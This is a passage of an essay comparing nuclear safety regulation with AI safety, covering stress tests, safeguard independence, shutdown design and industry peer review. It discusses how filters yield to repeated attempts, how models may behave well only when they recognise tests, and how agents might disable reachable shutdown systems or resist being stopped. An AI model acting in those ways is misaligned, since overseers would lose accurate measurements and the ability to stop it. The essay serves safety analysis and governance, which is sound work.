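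Stress tests are the one kind of evidence in which AI has an advantage over geology, because developers can attack a copy of their own system as often as they like, while no one can set off a magnitude 9 earthquake to test a sea wall. Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards realistic, open-ended tests, such as the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. They expect that measuring how much AI helps an attacker may require recruiting participants and comparing their results with and without it.

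The history of other technologies is weak evidence about AI systems. Hatz cites scholars who warn that the early nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it. This history is better evidence about organisations. TEPCO's managers waited for a clearer rule because the new evidence was disputed and expensive to act on, and managers in any industry can face the same situation.

### Attackers and models that adapt

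Unlike a storm, an attacker responds to safeguards by looking for their weak points, so the frequency of successful attacks depends on the safeguards as well as the hazard. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks cannot represent this dependence directly, because their arrows cannot form loops.

Nuclear security has dealt with human attackers for decades through the design basis threat, a description of the adversaries that a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, vehicles and help from insiders. The description has no return period. American plant owners do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's job.

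Since the 1970s, the NRC has had a description of the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defend against, called the design-basis threat. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after a man drove his car into the turbine building at Three Mile Island and, less than three weeks later, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. It strengthened the threat description by order in 2003, after the September 2001 attacks. The 2007 version added cyberattacks but left out attacks by aircraft.

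The main revisions thus followed attacks, as new flood standards followed floods. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the 2003 version was developed. NRC staff had removed some weapons from the draft after hearing from the industry, which made the list appear to reflect what companies thought they could reasonably defend against.

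Two features of the design basis threat transfer well to AI. First, it describes what attackers can do, so nobody has to guess how often they will attack. Second, owners must test their defences against people playing the attackers. Since 2005, American law has required mock attacks at each nuclear plant at least every three years. In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the exercises.

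The method transfers less well to attacks that are easy to repeat. Attackers rarely get a second try at raiding a nuclear plant. But if a filter on an AI model blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 300 varied attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. They can then reuse the successful wording and share it, after which the filter may stop almost nothing of that kind. Revising the description every decade or so would also be far too slow for attackers who gain a new tool with each model release.

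Models may also act differently when they can recognise a test, which was among the concerns experts listed at the workshop. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real runs, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, and running more of the same tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. They would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

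### Margins and shared failures

A dike's safety margin lasts a long time because sea level rises by a few millimetres a year. If an AI developer's safeguards could contain a model 1.5 times as capable as its current one, measured by the length of task it completes, that margin would last about 2.3 months at the pace estimated by the AI Security Institute. A tenfold margin would last about 13 months. Task length is a crude measure of danger, but any margin in capability needs a date by which staff must recheck it.

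Defence in depth suits a field in which no single method is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping safeguards, though it says they are unlikely to be sufficient on their own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit depends on independence. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

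Real safeguards probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each of the ten safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases a shared condition defeats them all at once. Two safeguards then fail together 1.8% of the time, three fail together 1.07% of the time, and all ten fail together 1.0% of the time. After the third safeguard, looking for the shared condition is far better than adding another safeguard.

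Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions but differ in others. One is a sudden rise in capability, since some techniques may work only up to a certain level. That would be a cliff edge that several safeguards could reach together. Another is that developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance that a technique brings. These judgements are theoretical, with no failure data behind them, so they are better for choosing research than for calculating risk.

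Using similar models for several jobs creates a common cause of failure. In some training methods, one model judges another's answers, and researchers have made this work even when both started from the same base model. A monitor that shares a base model with the model it watches may be misled by the same input or have the same blind spot. Using a different developer's model would help, but less if the two models were trained on much the same data.

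Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that developers should build values into a model from the start of training. They take the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as evidence that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe design is not enough. That lesson fits Chernobyl, whose reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled. But at Three Mile Island, an added barrier, the containment building, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The proposal also has a common-cause problem, because an existing model would rewrite the new model's training data and could pass on its faults. The paper presents early training in values as a possible extra layer of safety if it does not solve the problem alone.

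### Responses that work whatever the cause

Some nuclear rules start from a failure, such as the loss of all power, rather than from a particular cause, such as a flood. The AI counterpart is the ability to stop a model, cut it off from other systems and restore whatever it damaged. Rules of this kind probably transfer best because they do not require a forecast of what the model will do or how often.

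In one respect, an AI model is easier to shut down than a reactor, because reactor fuel needs cooling for months afterward, while a model does nothing when nobody is running it. A company that keeps the only copies of a model on its own computers can in principle stop them all at once.

Shutdown is a good safeguard only while a model's developer controls every copy. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, because anyone with suitable computers can run it. Developers therefore need to protect the model's files before they rely on shutdown, which is useless once the model has been published or stolen.

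Backup equipment must also survive the event that makes it necessary, as the dispute over portable generators at American nuclear plants showed. The system for stopping an AI agent should not run on a network or software service the agent can reach. Otherwise the agent could disable it, as the flood at Fukushima Daiichi disabled the switchgear for generators that were still intact.

Speed is a harder problem because AI agents can act much faster than people can respond. American nuclear plants had to be able to cope with a blackout for several hours while crews worked to restore power. If 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they complete 180,000 actions in the half hour that OpenAI's staff have to check a top-priority alert. Automatic shutdown would be faster, but each false alarm would interrupt valuable work, and staff who see many of them may raise the threshold or turn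 the shutdown system off.

Some models may also resist being stopped. Dung and Mai cite early evidence of this and suggest that researchers keep alternative training methods in reserve, including methods meant to produce systems that do not resist. These methods would be useful only if someone had tested them at scale beforehand, which takes money that could go to the main product.

Competition is the most serious obstacle because it can discourage companies from using a response they have available. A company that pauses can lose customers to one that does not, and a hospital or power company that depends on a model may suffer when the model stops. TEPCO's managers feared that admitting the danger would lead to a long shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but for weeks rather than years. Customers can reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping a way to work without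 the model, much as a hospital keeps its own generator.

The duty to re-evaluate a design when new evidence appears also carries over well to AI, provided that re-evaluation is faster. French reactors have a full safety review every ten years, whereas the length of tasks AI can complete doubles three times a year at the recent pace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the best safeguards can change each year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify them. A review should therefore happen before each major training run or release, and whenever an incident contradicts an assumption. TEPCO's request to the civil engineers shows that the duty also needs a deadline. Because a company that must act on bad news has a reason not to look for it, outsiders need the right to investigate.

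### Peer review on the nuclear model

In 2026, several people proposed that AI companies inspect one another, as the American nuclear industry has done since 1979. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, and INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its teams inspect plants, compare them and share the best practices.

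David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, argued in the Los Angeles Times for a peer body for AI companies. He distinguishes learning about new risks, which he thinks a peer body can do well, from imposing penalties. He thinks the body should begin with the few big companies working in the United States. He expects few companies to lend their best engineers or risk exposing their secrets, and suggests that the body hire its own experts at good salaries.

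In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science), Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath proposes that companies test one another's models before release and agree on red lines, with the state enforcing them in the background. He concedes that this arrangement could become a cartel or a public-relations exercise. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) had already drawn lessons from aviation and nuclear power for two existing AI consortia.

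INPO has support that an AI body would lack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the nuclear industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. The NRC can also revoke a licence, and INPO once helped force out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a compulsory insurance scheme that would encourage AI developers to form their own mutual, though he names competition law and distrust between rivals as obstacles. He estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about 20 billion dollars, far less than the Fukushima accident has cost.

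Voluntary membership is already a problem in the nuclear industry. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Three months later TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join the institute itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the utilities of 1979, which sold power in separate regions and rarely competed for customers.

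A good peer body can also become a reason to weaken the regulator. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. The threat of government intervention helped keep INPO's members in line, but Victor himself doubts that the American government can still make that threat credibly. A Lawfare article argues for a government supervisor built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, though it predicts that the supervisor's attitude would depend on which party is in power.

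The model can change when another industry copies it, as happened in offshore oil. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the presidential commission considered an INPO for drilling companies, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In 2011 the industry set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its lobbying organisation, although the commission had wanted a body independent of the institute.

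The evidence that INPO prevents severe accidents is weaker than its supporters suggest. American plants have had none since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years, but even at the worldwide rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 41% chance of having none in that time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an INPO member, found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. The evidence is better for events that happen often enough to count. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO's work with reducing unplanned shutdowns.

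The utilities founded INPO mainly because Three Mile Island had shown a need for competent operators, and INPO's reviews focus on how people run a plant. TEPCO belonged to INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose reviews before 2011 also focused on operations and did not test whether a plant's design tsunami was high enough. An AI body that copied them could confirm that a company follows its own framework while nobody checks whether the framework's thresholds and scenarios are right.
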